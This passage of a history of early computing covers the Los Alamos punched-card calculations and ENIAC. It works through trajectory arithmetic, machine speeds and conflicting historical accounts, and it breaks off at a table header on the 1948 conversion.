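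The laboratory ordered three 601 multipliers, a tabulator that added and printed, a keypunch, a sorter, a collator for merging decks, and a punch that copied cards. They arrived on 4 April 1944. IBM could not send anyone to install them because the site was secret, so Frankel, Nelson and the physicist Richard Feynman assembled them from the wiring diagrams. Most of the operators were soldiers with some scientific or technical training, and none had used punched-card machines. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician who had trained on IBM equipment at Princeton, designed the plugboard wiring and taught the operators.

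By then the laboratory had given the machines a different problem. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, and the designers needed to know how the shock wave would travel inwards. The solution to the equations can't be written as a formula, so the laboratory calculated the state of the material at one instant, used that to calculate its state a moment later, and so on. Harlow and Metropolis, in *Computing & Computers*, explain that each card held the values for one point in the material, and a deck held the values for the whole bomb at one instant. To advance one time step, the operators ran the deck through about a dozen machines, each of which took 1 to 5 seconds per card.

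Feynman later used a deck of 50 cards as an example. At these rates, one step for such a deck took between 10 and 50 minutes of machine time, plus the time operators spent carrying cards, changing plugboards and finding faults.

### One interpolation, done both ways

The programmers built these calculations from very small steps. Archer gives the example of finding the value halfway between two entries in a table, *c* = (*a* + *b*)/2. With *a* = 412,306 and *b* = 415,118, the work went as follows.

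| Stage | Human computer | Punched-card machines |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A supervisor writes a sheet with a row for each step | A programmer draws a flow sheet and a wiring diagram, and an operator wires the plugboard |
| Finding *a* and *b* | She looks up both numbers and writes them in the first two rows | The copying punch reads *a* from one card and *b* from another, and punches both on a third card with a 5 in the last column |
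| Moving the cards | None | An operator takes the new card to the sorter, which merges it into the deck, and then takes the deck to the multiplier |
| Adding | She adds them on the calculator and writes down 827,424 | The multiplier reads the card and adds, giving 827,424 |
| Halving | She divides by 2 and writes down 413,712 | The multiplier turns the 5 into 0.5 and multiplies, giving 413,712 |
| Recording | Already done | The multiplier punches 413,712 on a fourth card |

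The extra 5 is there because the standard 601 could not divide. Archer counts eleven machine steps, not including the times an operator moved the cards.

Nobody would have used three machines for a single interpolation. Los Alamos used them to fill in 1,000 cards for each material in the bomb, starting from a much sparser set of values that people had worked out on desk calculators. The setup time is the same for one card or a thousand. If setup takes a time *S*, each case takes the machines a time *m*, and each case takes a person a longer time *h*, the machines finish *n* cases first when

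*S* + *nm* < *nh*, or *n* > *S*/(*h* − *m*).

Suppose that setting up the machines takes half an hour, a person needs 20 seconds for each interpolation, and a card spends 3 seconds at each of three machines, or 9 seconds in all. The machines are then faster on any job of more than about 164 cards. They finish 1,000 cards in 3 hours, while one person takes more than five and a half. But five people sharing the cards finish in 67 minutes. On these assumptions, whether the machines are faster depends on how many people they are compared with.

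### The contest

In March 1944, Frankel and his colleagues had a program for the implosion problem, but the IBM machines they needed to run it had not arrived. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that they tested it with a room full of women, each using a Marchant calculator to do a single operation. One multiplied, one added and another cubed, and each passed her result to the next on an index card. This was much faster than having each person do all the steps, and it matched the speed they had predicted for the IBM machines.

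Whereas de Prony had divided the work to suit people who could only add and subtract, the organisers at Los Alamos divided it to suit machines that had not yet arrived. The new arrangement made the people faster too. Feynman doesn't explain why, but presumably each woman saved time by repeating one set of keystrokes and not having to work out what came next. The whole gain came from reorganising the work, because everyone was using the same calculators as before.

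The race took place in April, once the machines were running. Harlow and Metropolis describe it as a check that Feynman and the others had put the machines together properly, since matching numbers from both sides would mean the wiring was right. Feynman turned it into a competition and cheered on the human computers, who took an early lead. Then they tired, and the machines overtook them. Archer reports that the machines gave correct results and finished the calculation in May.

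Accounts differ on how long the people kept up.

- About two days. Archer says "a couple of days", and Lewis describes a near tie for two days. The physicist Herbert Anderson (1986), in *Metropolis, Monte Carlo, and the MANIAC*, has the teams "neck and neck" for two days and the machines pulling ahead in the next day or two.
- One day. The Nuclear Museum's *The Human Computers of Los Alamos* (2017) has the people winning on the first day, and the Department of Energy's *Computers* has them keeping pace on it.
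- Possibly less than a day. In a recording in the Nuclear Museum's *Computing*, Nicholas Metropolis, who helped to run the calculations at Los Alamos, remembers the women leading at first and tiring "as the day wore on".

Metropolis is the only one of these who was close to the event, but he was speaking decades later and may not have meant a single day literally. Anderson told his version at a conference in Metropolis's honour, so the two-day figure may also come from Metropolis. Feynman organised the race but leaves the race out of his memoir. His remark that the women got tired while the machines could work three shifts comes from his account of the March rehearsal, although the Department of Energy applies it to the race. None of these accounts records how many cards either side completed or how many mistakes it made, so we can't tell from them whether one day or two is right. They agree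 that the people were at least as fast at the start and lost because they got tired.

The machines therefore won mainly because they could run for longer. A multiplier that needed a few seconds for each card was hardly faster than a practised woman at a Marchant calculator. But the punched-card group went on to work three shifts a day, six days a week, which kept the machines running for 144 hours. One team of people working eight hours a day would put in 48 hours over the same six days. At equal speed, the machines would do three times as much in a week.

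Three teams of human computers working in rotation could, in principle, have closed that gap. The laboratory didn't try this because, according to Lewis, housing at Los Alamos was too scarce to expand the group far enough. The machines therefore competed against a single team with nobody to relieve it. They outlasted that team on a repetitive problem in April 1944, but this doesn't show that they could multiply faster than people or that they would have won on a problem that needed solving only once.

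### The people who ran the machines

Unlike the machines, the operators needed rest, but they could change shifts every eight hours without interrupting the calculation because the next crew continued with the same deck of cards. Lewis puts the crews at about 20 people, close to the size of the hand-computing group. Women worked in both the IBM and hand-computing groups. The Nuclear Museum states that the IBM group consisted mainly of women, but Archer's list of 20 operators includes only about five women's names, and most of the rest are soldiers.

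Dust from the unpaved roads at Los Alamos got into the relays, and Harlow and Metropolis estimate that it caused an error in at least one of every three time steps. The operators had no time to repeat everything, so they corrected only errors in the more significant digits. Lewis reports that the first implosion problem took three months.

Feynman took over supervision of the group in early 1945. By his account, it had finished three problems in nine months and then finished nine in the next three. He gave most of the credit to a lecture in which he was allowed to tell the soldiers what the numbers they punched were for. They had not known before, and afterwards they began working at night and inventing better methods. Feynman appears to have made the early period sound worse than it was, since Lewis counts eight problems by the end of 1944 and 17 in 1945. Some of the improvement also came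 from new multipliers that IBM had built specially for the laboratory, which came into use in November 1944. But Archer also finds a sharp change, from less than one problem a month to twelve between April and July 1945, and the machines did not change during that period.

Part of the gain came from running two or three problems at once. The tabulator and sorter would otherwise have stood idle while one deck was at the multiplier, so the operators sent other decks, on cards of different colours, round behind it. They finished more problems each month this way, although each one still took as long. When the physicist Robert Christy asked for a result within about a month, Feynman at first told him it was impossible, because each problem took much longer than the monthly output suggested.

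The operators managed it by changing how they dealt with errors. A wrong number on one card affected only its neighbours in the next time step, then their neighbours in the step after that. The operators let the deck of 50 cards continue instead of stopping it, and made up a separate deck of about ten cards around the mistake. The small deck went through the machines faster, caught up with the large one, and replaced the cards that the error had spoiled.

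Human computers also did part of each implosion calculation. When the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the equations became too complicated for the machines. The operators then handed the problem to the hand-computing group one floor above and took it back once the wave had crossed.

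## How ENIAC computed a shell's path

The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory at Aberdeen had to do calculations much like those for implosion at Los Alamos. Its staff started from the position and speed of a shell as it left the gun, worked out where it would be a moment later, and repeated the step until the shell reached the ground. Los Alamos had completed about 25 implosion problems by the end of 1945, while Aberdeen needed thousands of shell paths for each new combination of gun and shell.

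### Firing tables

Some heavy guns of the Second World War could throw a shell twenty miles, farther than the gunner could see. He aimed with a printed firing table, which listed the range at each barrel elevation for one type of gun and shell. Ceruzzi explains in *Faster, Faster* that it also listed the shell's speed on landing, which matters for piercing armour. Further tables corrected for wind, weather and the rotation of the Earth. According to the National Museum of the United States Army, tables that worked in rainy Germany were useless in Algeria.

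The War Department (1946) explained in its press release on ENIAC that the Army could not use a new gun until its firing table was ready. Weapons never piled up at shipping depots for lack of tables, but preventing this took two large calculating machines and about 200 trained human computers. For each pair of gun and shell, the laboratory had to calculate between two and four thousand trajectories for altitude and range alone, according to an earlier history that Martin (1995) cites in *ENIAC*.

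### Why a formula was not enough

In a vacuum, a shell's path follows from a simple formula. If the shell leaves the gun at 400 metres a second horizontally and 300 vertically, gravity stops its climb after 30.6 seconds, and it takes the same time to fall. It lands after 61 seconds, about 24,500 metres away.

Air makes this much harder. The drag on a shell depends on its speed, but its speed depends on how much the drag has already slowed it, so nobody can work out either one first. The air also thins with height, so the drag changes as the shell climbs. The Army knew how drag varied with speed only from test firings, which gave it a table of measurements but no simple formula.

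The astronomer F. R. Moulton gave the Army a method for calculating trajectories in small steps during the First World War. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, sets out the equations:

*x*″ = −*F* *x*′

*y*″ = −*F* *y*′ − *g*

*F* = *G*(*v*) *H*(*y*) / *C*

- *x* is the horizontal distance the shell has covered and *y* is its height, here in metres.
- *x*′ and *y*′ are its horizontal and vertical speeds, and *x*″ and *y*″ are the rates at which those speeds change.
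- *g* is the pull of gravity, which takes 9.8 metres a second off the vertical speed every second.
- *v* is the shell's total speed, √(*x*′² + *y*′²).
- *G*(*v*) is the drag on a standard shell at that speed, from the table of measurements. The letter comes from Gâvre, where the French artillery did the firing.
- *H*(*y*) is the density of the air at height *y*, as a fraction of its density at the ground.
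- *C* is a number for the particular shell. The larger it is, the less the air slows the shell.
- *F* combines all of this into the fraction of its speed that the shell is losing to the air each second.

To follow a few steps by hand, we can replace the measured table with an invented rule, *G*(*v*)/*C* = 0.0001 × *v*. For air density, the Army's 1921 instructions used *H* = 10^(−0.000045*y*), which is 1 at the ground and about 0.9 at 1,000 metres.

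At the muzzle *v* is 500, so *F* is 0.0001 × 500 × 1 = 0.05. Air resistance reduces the horizontal speed by 0.05 × 400 = 20 metres a second each second. It reduces the vertical speed by 0.05 × 300 = 15, and gravity reduces it by another 9.8, or 24.8 in all. One second later the shell has moved 400 metres along and 300 up, and its speeds are 380 and 275.2. The next line starts from these numbers.

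| Time (s) | *x* | *y* | *x*′ | *y*′ | *v* | *F* | *x*″ | *y*″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 400.0 | 300.0 | 500.0 | 0.0500 | −20.0 | −24.8 |
| 1 | 400.0 | 300.0 | 380.0 | 275.2 | 469.2 | 0.0455 | −17.3 | −22.3 |
| 2 | 780.0 | 575.2 | 362.7 | 252.9 | 442.2 | 0.0417 | −15.1 | −20.3 |
| 3 | 1,142.7 | 828.1 | 347.6 | 232.6 | | | | |

In a vacuum the shell would have covered 1,200 metres by this time.

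The table still puts the shell too far along, because it uses a speed of 400 metres a second for the whole of the first second, although the shell has slowed to about 380 by the end. Moulton's method dealt with such errors by successive approximation, which means using the rough answer to calculate a better one, and repeating this until the answer stops changing. If we repeat the first step with the average of the starting and finishing values, the distance comes out at 390.7 metres. A second correction gives 390.6, and a third gives 390.6 again, so the computer can move on to the next step.

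Shorter steps also reduce the error, but they require more arithmetic, and each rounding adds a small error. According to ENIAC's builders, the mathematician Hans Rademacher worked out the best step length for the project.

### The person with a form

Human computers at Aberdeen did this on printed forms, much as Maskelyne's computers had when they calculated the Moon's positions. Bullynck quotes the 1921 instructions, in which the computer works line by line, going back and forth between a "trajectory sheet" and a smaller "computing sheet". The computer looked up logarithms so that every multiplication became an addition. In the example above, the logarithm of 0.05 is −1.30103 and that of 400 is 2.60206, which add up to 1.30103, the logarithm of 20. The drag table listed *G* against *v*²/100 instead of *v*, which spared the computer a square root on every line.

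The method had two practical advantages. When the laboratory measured the drag on a new shape of shell, it gave the computers a new table, and they worked as before. Once they had one trajectory, they could compute others with slightly different starting conditions in a single run through the steps, without repeated corrections.

By the Second World War, human computers had desk calculators and multiplied directly. Ceruzzi writes that most of those at the University of Pennsylvania, which worked for Aberdeen, were recent graduates of women's colleges.

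### The differential analyser

Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described his plan for a differential analyser at a mathematical meeting in 1929. Two men from Army Ordnance in the audience went straight up to him to ask whether it could calculate trajectories. One was L. S. Dederick, who ran the computing at Aberdeen. The laboratory got its own analyser in 1935. The U.S. Army's *ENIAC* describes it as a Depression-era relief project.

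The machine's main component was the wheel-and-disc integrator. A small wheel stands on its edge on a flat, turning disc, which rolls it. At the centre of the disc the wheel doesn't turn, and the further out it stands, the faster it turns. A wheel with a radius of 2 centimetres makes three turns for each turn of the disc when it stands 6 centimetres from the centre, and one and a half when it stands 3 centimetres from the centre.

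The disc turns steadily to represent the passing of time, while a screw keeps adjusting the wheel's distance from the centre to match the shell's acceleration. The wheel's turning adds up the acceleration over time, giving the gain in speed. A wheel of radius *a* turns through (1/*a*)∫*r* d*t*, where *r* is its distance from the centre and *t* is the angle through which the disc has turned. A second integrator adds up the speed in the same way to give the position. Shafts connected the integrators so that each new speed changed the drag, which in turn changed the speed.

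The drag table was drawn as a curve on paper, which an attendant traced with a pointer as the machine ran. The pointer's height set the drag. Aberdeen's analyser had ten integrators. The Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania had an analyser with fourteen, which the Army hired in June 1942 for its exclusive use.

An integrator wheel only rests on its disc, so it slips if it has to push anything heavy. Each wheel therefore drove a torque amplifier, a device that copied its motion with more force. According to Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), which gives the Army's side, these amplifiers often failed towards the end of a long trajectory, and the operators lost the whole run. Engineers at the Moore School replaced them with electronic amplifiers and fitted photoelectric devices to follow the curves. Weik credits these changes with raising the analysers' output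 at least tenfold. Most of the gain probably came from fewer breakdowns, since the quoted times for a single run are all between 15 and 30 minutes.

The analyser was fast but not very accurate, because every slip or worn part added error to the answer. In a digital machine, small physical errors don't affect the result as long as the machine can still distinguish one digit from the next. Bullynck cites Polachek, who wrote about computing trajectories at Aberdeen, as recalling that the analyser's results were less accurate than hand calculations. The analyser also had to run every trajectory in full, even when it had already computed a neighbouring one.

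### ENIAC's contract and its arithmetic

In 1942 Mauchly, then teaching at the Moore School, wrote a memorandum proposing an electronic machine that would use the human computers' method rather than the analyser's. He expected it to calculate a trajectory in a minute or two. Early in 1943 Herman Goldstine, a mathematician and Army officer who supervised the computing at the Moore School, asked him and Eckert for an outline. In April the formal proposal called the machine an "Electronic Diff. Analyzer". "Diff." stood for "difference", because the machine would work with differences between numbers instead of with turning wheels.

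The contract of 5 June 1943 provided $61,700 for six months of research and a report. Nine supplements raised the total to $486,804.22, according to U.S. Army Ordnance's *Historical Monograph, Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961). The War Department told newspapers in 1946 that the machine had cost about $400,000.

Paul Gillon, the officer who obtained the money, wanted a working machine quickly. When the engineers became interested in a new kind of memory that would hold far more numbers, he had them stick with the counters they had already tested and got a separate contract for a second machine.

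Each of these ring counters held one digit in a loop of ten electronic switches, numbered 0 to 9, with exactly one on at a time. An electrical pulse turned that switch off and the next one on. The ring therefore worked like one of Pascal's wheels, but without moving parts. To add 5 to a ring that stood at 7, another unit sent it five pulses. The ring stepped through 8, 9, 0 and 1 to 2, and recorded a carry for the ring on its left when it passed from 9 to 0.

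ENIAC had twenty accumulators. Each was made up of ten rings and a counter for the sign, and could store a ten-digit number and add another number to it. All the digits of a number travelled at the same time along separate wires, and a central clock sent out a pulse every 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* (Eckert, Mauchly and colleagues, 1945) divides an addition into twenty pulse times, with ten for the digits, seven for the carries and three for the control circuits to get ready. An addition therefore took 200 microseconds, and the machine could do 5,000 a second.

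ENIAC gave the carries their own seven pulse times, so a ring finished receiving its digit before any carry arrived. This avoided a problem that makers of key-driven adding machines had struggled with, in which a carry reached a wheel while it was already turning.

The rings could only step forwards, so the machine subtracted by adding. To take 527 from 801 on three rings, it would replace 527 with 1,000 − 527 = 473 and add that to 801. The sum is 1,274, but three rings hold only the last three digits, 274, which is the correct answer. ENIAC did the same with ten digits.

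An Arithmometer multiplied by repeated addition. ENIAC instead had a multiplication table up to 9 × 9 wired into its circuits and could multiply a whole number by one digit in a single addition time. It kept the tens and the units of the products in separate accumulators and added the two totals at the end. The accompanying table shows the steps for 47 × 36.

| Digit of 36 | Products from the built-in table | Tens, in their places | Units, in their places |
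|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (that is, 30) | 4 × 3 = **1**2 and 7 × 3 = **2**1 | 1,200 | 210 |
| 6 | 4 × 6 = **2**4 and 7 × 6 = **4**2 | 240 | 42 |
| Total | | 1,440 | 252 |

The last step is 1,440 + 252 = 1,692. Processing the digits of a ten-digit multiplier takes ten addition times. Starting the table, correcting for negative numbers, adding the tens to the units, and sending out the product while the next pair of numbers comes in take one each, for a total of fourteen, or 2.8 milliseconds. Weik and the Army's monograph both give 2.6 milliseconds, or thirteen addition times, which may leave out the final transfer.

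Operators set the drag table by hand on the switches of one of ENIAC's three function tables, each of which held 104 entries of twelve digits. ENIAC could fetch an entry in a thousandth of a second and then calculate the values between entries. It kept the drag data separate from the sequence of steps, as Bullynck observes the older methods had done with the human computer's table of *G* and the analyser's curve.

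Cables and switches set the order of the operations. A unit called the master programmer counted how many times ENIAC had repeated a group of steps and could switch to a different group when a number became negative. This allowed ENIAC to stop calculating a trajectory when the shell's height *y* dropped below zero. The machine used about 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room 30 feet by 50.

### The demonstration of February 1946

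ENIAC was finished in the autumn of 1945, after Japan had surrendered, so human computers and older machines had calculated the wartime firing tables. The Army dedicated it on 15 February 1946. Time reported that about fifty scientists and mathematicians went to see the machine calculate a trajectory in less time than the shell would take to land.

Reporters also saw a demonstration. Martin dates it to Saturday 14 February, but that day was a Thursday. The War Department's press release was for use on the 16th but has a distribution mark of 30 January, so newspapers may have had the information well before the ceremony.

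Martin quotes Arthur Burks, the mathematician who ran the press demonstration. Burks announced that he would add 5,000 numbers together and pushed the button, and ENIAC finished in a second, before the reporters had looked up. It must have been adding numbers already inside it, probably the same one again and again, so the reporters were seeing its operation speed. Reading 5,000 separate numbers from punched cards would have taken more than five minutes, because ENIAC read two cards a second and each card held at most eight ten-digit numbers.

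Burks then ran a trajectory for a shell that would fly for 30 seconds, and ENIAC computed it in 20. This made a memorable demonstration, but gunners worked from printed tables, so nobody needed the answer before the shell landed. The Army cared about how ENIAC's time compared with that of its existing methods, and accounts differ on how long those took.

### Where the 20 hours come from

Weik gave the familiar comparison in his 1961 history. For a shell that stayed in the air for 60 seconds, he put the work at about 20 hours for a trained human computer using a desk calculator, 15 minutes for the differential analyser and 30 seconds for ENIAC. His account is the earliest of these to give all three times, and it appeared fifteen years after the demonstration. He worked for the Ballistic Research Laboratories and may have had their records, but he doesn't say whether the 20 hours included checking.

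Other accounts give different times. Burks remembered that a trajectory half as long as Weik's took three days by hand and half an hour on the analyser. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours by hand. Ceruzzi gives "at least several hours" by hand and about twenty minutes on the analyser. An article by the American Physical Society gives up to 40 hours by hand and half an hour on the analyser, but also repeats Weik's figures.

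*Herman Goldstine*, a biographical article, gives 12 days for one trajectory, which looks like a slip for 12 hours. According to the article, one person would need more than four years to compute a table of about 3,000 trajectories. That fits 12 hours each, which comes to 36,000 hours, or 4.1 years of work day and night. At 12 days each, the table would take almost a century.

The table compares these times, counting Burks's three days as 24 working hours.

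| Source | By hand | Analyser | ENIAC | Person to analyser | Person to ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weik, 60-second flight | 20 hours | 15 minutes | 30 seconds | 80 to 1 | 2,400 to 1 |
| Burks in Martin, 30-second flight | 24 hours | 30 minutes | 20 seconds | 48 to 1 | 4,320 to 1 |
| American Physical Society, first version | Up to 40 hours | 30 minutes | | Up to 80 to 1 | |
| University of Pennsylvania | 12 hours | | 30 seconds | | 1,440 to 1 |

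Bullynck says the analyser was about fifty times as fast as a human computer, apparently based on a paper that Dederick published in 1940. This is probably the most reliable of the ratios, because Dederick ran both kinds of computing at Aberdeen and wrote before anyone had ENIAC to promote. It excludes the time spent setting up the machine and processing its results. If a trajectory took 15 minutes on the analyser, the ratio implies 12 and a half hours by hand, close to the University of Pennsylvania's figure. If it took 30 minutes, the ratio implies 25 hours, close to Burks's three days. The hand times may therefore differ largely because people had different trajectories in mind.

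On any of these figures, a machine could calculate a trajectory faster than a person well before ENIAC. If Weik's times are right, the analyser was 80 times as fast as a person and ENIAC was 30 times as fast as the analyser, which gives the ratio of 2,400 to 1. For a single trajectory, machines overtook a person with a desk calculator in speed no later than 1940, and probably in 1935, when Aberdeen's analyser was ready. The date for accuracy is later, because people were still more accurate than the analyser. ENIAC could match their accuracy as well as beat their speed, because it used the same step-by-step method as they did and carried ten digits.

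In November 1945, Goldstine compared ENIAC with a hypothetical relay machine, not with human computers, in a report he wrote with Eckert, Mauchly and the project's supervisor, John Brainerd. Their example was the flow of air around the nose of a shell, a problem with about 90,000 multiplications. ENIAC would need about 5 minutes for the arithmetic, while the relay machine, at one second per multiplication, would need 25 hours, or 300 times as long. When the time both machines needed to record their results was included, the totals were about half an hour and 33 hours, which reduced ENIAC's advantage to 66 to 1.

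Elsewhere in the same report, Eckert and colleagues put ENIAC at about 100 times the speed of existing machines. The War Department gave a figure of 1,000 times in its press release, and Ceruzzi gives 500. These estimates may be for different things, since the ratio for the arithmetic alone can easily be several times the ratio for the whole job.

### Inside the 30 seconds

The article on Goldstine puts a trajectory at about 750 calculations, which is plausible for a person. Each round of the worked example above needs about six multiplications or divisions, so two rounds per second over a 60-second flight would take 720.

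If all 750 were ten-digit multiplications, ENIAC would have finished them in 2.1 seconds, or 7 per cent of the 30. Eckert and colleagues estimated that a problem's total computing time, including additions and everything else inside the machine, was usually two or three times its multiplication time. That brings the total to between 4 and 6 seconds, which leaves some 24 to 26 seconds of the 30.

Punching the results could account for the gap. ENIAC punched 100 cards a minute, or one every 0.6 seconds, so about 40 cards would fill the gap if the machine waited for each one. But ENIAC could calculate while it punched, and its designers chose slow card equipment because firing tables needed little input and output.

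ENIAC may also have done far more than 750 multiplications. The builders pointed out that existing methods were designed to reduce the amount of arithmetic, which might no longer matter on a machine that did arithmetic so quickly. ENIAC could take much shorter steps than a person would have patience for. If it spent the whole 30 seconds computing, then by the builders' rule it would have done between 3,600 and 5,400 multiplications, about five to seven times the human number. Both explanations could be partly true, and Weik gives no breakdown of the 30 seconds that would settle it.

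Multiplication was a small part of the person's time too. A person who did 750 calculations in 20 hours spent an average of 96 seconds on each. If the desk calculator took 10 seconds to multiply, the multiplications would take just over two hours, leaving almost 18 for looking up tables, entering numbers, writing down results and checking. ENIAC saved those hours as well, because it looked up the drag and moved numbers between operations automatically.

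### One person or two hundred

At Aberdeen, a staff of 200 people who each took 20 hours over a trajectory would together finish one every six minutes. An analyser took 15 minutes, so on Weik's figures it was equal to 80 people. The Army's two analysers together were equal to 160, which made them slightly slower than the whole staff. ENIAC took 30 seconds, so it was twelve times as fast as the staff.

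A firing table of 3,000 trajectories would take the staff 300 hours each, or about 37 eight-hour days. It would take one analyser 750 hours, a month of running day and night, and ENIAC 25 hours.

These figures are simplified, because the staff didn't spend all their time on whole trajectories. The analysers did part of the work, and the human computers completed the tables from the analysers' results. The 25 hours also exclude any time lost to faults and the several hours it could take to set ENIAC's cables and switches. The builders thought they could ignore the setup time for firing tables, because ENIAC would then repeat the same steps for days.

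## ENIAC at work, 1945 to 1955

ENIAC's first problem was the design of a hydrogen bomb, which needed a different setup from the firing tables its builders had planned for.

### The first problem

Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel, who had both run calculations at Los Alamos, came to Philadelphia late in 1945 to test a bomb design called the Super. ENIAC started on the problem in December. According to *Faster, Faster*, it took a million punched cards. ENIAC's accumulators held only twenty numbers, so the physicists divided the work into sections. ENIAC punched the results of each section on cards, and operators fed them back in for the next.

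The building caused trouble too. Haigh and Priestley, in *Working on ENIAC*, report a fire in October 1945 and floods in October and December. Melting snow came in on 25 December, and about five men were still mopping up and emptying buckets when Mauchly went home at three in the morning.

Ceruzzi writes that the results showed Edward Teller's design would not work. They can't have settled the matter, because it took further ENIAC runs in the summer of 1950 to persuade Teller, according to the website of *ENIAC in Action*, a book by Haigh, Priestley and Rope.

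The Army formally accepted ENIAC in July 1946 but left it in Philadelphia for the rest of the year. The British physicist Douglas Hartree used it from April to July to calculate how air flows over a surface at supersonic speed, and D. H. Lehmer ran a problem in number theory. Weik mentions trajectories among the year's work, but ENIAC was not yet routinely producing firing tables.

### Cables and switches

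ENIAC originally had no list of instructions to read. Each unit had switches, called program controls, that set what it did when an electrical pulse arrived. To add the number in accumulator 10 to the number in accumulator 11 and then multiply, the operators did the following:

1. They ran cables from the output of accumulator 10 and the input of accumulator 11 to the same set of wires, so that the number could travel between them.
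2. They set a control on accumulator 10 to send and a control on accumulator 11 to receive.
3. They plugged both controls into one program line, so that a single pulse started both.
4. They ran a cable from one of these controls to a second program line, and plugged the multiplier into that. When the addition ended, the control sent out a pulse that started the multiplication.

Before connecting any cables, the programmers wrote all of this down in a set-up table. *A Logical Coding System Applied to the ENIAC* (Clippinger, 1948) describes sheets of paper with about 27 columns, one for each accumulator and other unit. The operations ran down the page in chronological order. Several units could work at once, which saved time but meant the programmer had to track when each would finish.

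The number of controls limited the length of a program. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, count 240 on the accumulators and 24 on the multiplier. A program could therefore include at most 24 separate multiplication instructions, though ENIAC could repeat each one as often as needed.

Clippinger, a mathematician at Aberdeen, said that changing ENIAC from one problem to another took a day, and Ceruzzi says a day or two. U.S. Army Ordnance refers to "weeks of checking and set-up time". Probably the shorter figures cover only the plugging and switch-setting, while the longer one also includes planning and testing. The University of Pennsylvania article *Penn's ENIAC, the World's First Electronic Computer, Turns 80* (Magubane, 2026) presents the rewiring as what set ENIAC apart from other machines of its time. Rewiring made ENIAC flexible, but Ceruzzi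 points out that it also discouraged people from using the machine for short problems.

### The six women and their successors

In the spring of 1945 the Army chose ENIAC's first operators from the human computers who were calculating firing tables in Philadelphia. They were Frances Bilas, Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Kathleen McNulty, Betty Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. *The Women of ENIAC* (Fritz, 1996) contains recollections from several of them and their colleagues.

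Lila Todd, who supervised one of the eight computing sections, recalled that each supervisor had to name one person the section could spare. The supervisors themselves could not apply, because the Army did not want to interrupt work on the firing tables. Jennings remembered a meeting with about a dozen candidates. Herman Goldstine asked her what she knew about electricity, and when she began to recite a formula, he explained that he wanted to know whether she was afraid of it. She got the job as the second reserve, after others had turned it down or were away.

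Five of them spent part of that summer at Aberdeen learning to use punched-card machines, and Bilas joined the group afterwards. ENIAC had no manual yet, so the six learned how it worked by studying its block diagrams and questioning the engineers. On the hydrogen bomb problem they only set switches and connected cables, because Metropolis and Frankel had done the programming. That autumn they were assigned to program the trajectory themselves, and they worked on it in pairs. They could start from a detailed plan for a trajectory that the engineers had drawn in December 1943.

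Lichterman and Wescoff calculated a test trajectory by hand, following the same steps that ENIAC would take, so that the others could check the machine's numbers against it. About two weeks before the demonstration of February 1946, the Goldstines asked Snyder and Jennings to put the program on the machine for the first time. The night before the demonstration, the program ran correctly except that it didn't stop when the shell reached the ground. The two women looked for the fault until about two in the morning. Snyder worked it out overnight, came in and fixed it by changing one switch on the master programmer.

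Many writers call the six women the first programmers. Haigh and Priestley call them operators, and say their duties included wiring, feeding in cards, running the punched-card machines, finding faults and helping scientists to design setups. Haigh and Priestley also object that the usual praise leaves out most of the people who did the manual work, including almost 50 women who helped to build ENIAC in 1944 alone.

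Four of the six moved to Aberdeen with the machine, but only Lichterman stayed as long as two years. Many of their successors were also women. Homé McAllister, who had calculated firing tables by hand before moving to the punched-card section and then to ENIAC, recalled that each programmer still had a desk calculator for working out test runs. Once, a program for tracking a V-2 rocket began to give erratic results. The programmers eventually found that the rocket had gone much higher than anyone had told them it would, so they added new branches to the program.

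### Faults

ENIAC's operators rarely switched it off, because tubes tended to burn out when the power came on. Ceruzzi says that in Philadelphia it ran for about 20 hours between tube failures, which he considers a remarkably good record. He adds that in one hour without a failure it could do more than the Bell Labs Model V, a relay machine also built for ballistics, could do in fifteen days running continuously.

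This comparison assumes that ENIAC spent the hour computing. The Army switched it off in November 1946 and took it apart for the move to Aberdeen. Its operators logged "ENIAC starts up again" on 29 July 1947, but Haigh and colleagues found that it did little useful work for the rest of that year. In December 1947, according to Haigh and Priestley, it spent only two hours a week on production. Setting up and testing problems took 17 per cent of its time, and checking, diagnosing and repairing the hardware took 49 per cent.

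Tubes caused nine out of ten interruptions, by the Army's count. The checking routine alone took about eight hours. Ceruzzi says that poorly soldered joints caused only a few faults, which the engineers quickly fixed. Haigh and Priestley report that Homer Spence, who maintained ENIAC at Aberdeen, found so many bad joints that he resoldered every joint in the machine. Both accounts may be right if the move from Philadelphia loosened joints that had been sound there.

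Frank Grubbs, a statistician at the laboratory, used three weeks of machine time before he got any useful output. He lost time to intermittent faults, failing power supplies and results he couldn't reproduce. Preparations for a visit by the Secretary of the Army and an error in the mathematics also delayed him. Haigh told *Communications of the ACM* that ENIAC "would complete its work in a flash" and then spend most of its time waiting for people.

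ENIAC became much more reliable. Weik dates the end of the worst difficulties to February 1949, and reports that the machine ran without trouble for about 100 hours a week, or 60 per cent of the time, in its last six years. In the early 1950s the Army gave ENIAC its own generator, because changes in the mains voltage had been causing errors. Maintenance staff also learned to find and replace a failed tube in 15 minutes, according to the Computer History Museum.

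### The conversion of 1948

In the spring of 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested permanently wiring ENIAC to respond to a fixed set of numbered instructions. Programmers would write each new problem as a list of two-digit codes, operators would set the codes on the dials of the function tables, and ENIAC would read and carry them out one at a time. Adele Goldstine wrote the first detailed plan that July. Jennings, by then Jean Bartik, led a group of five who worked on it in Philadelphia.

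Metropolis began installing the new system on 29 March 1948, for a simulation of nuclear chain reactions. ENIAC ran a program in the new form before an audience on 12 April. Haigh and colleagues consider this the first time any computer had run a program written in the modern way, as a sequence of coded instructions in numbered memory locations. Production started on 17 April, but faults soon stopped it. On 28 April Metropolis slowed ENIAC's clock from 100,000 pulses a second to 60,000. The machine then became reliable and finished the simulation on 10 May.

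The new system made ENIAC slower, because it had to read and decode each instruction and could no longer do several at once. The accompanying table compares the times.

| Operation | Original system | After conversion | After conversion, with the slower clock |
|---|---|---|---|
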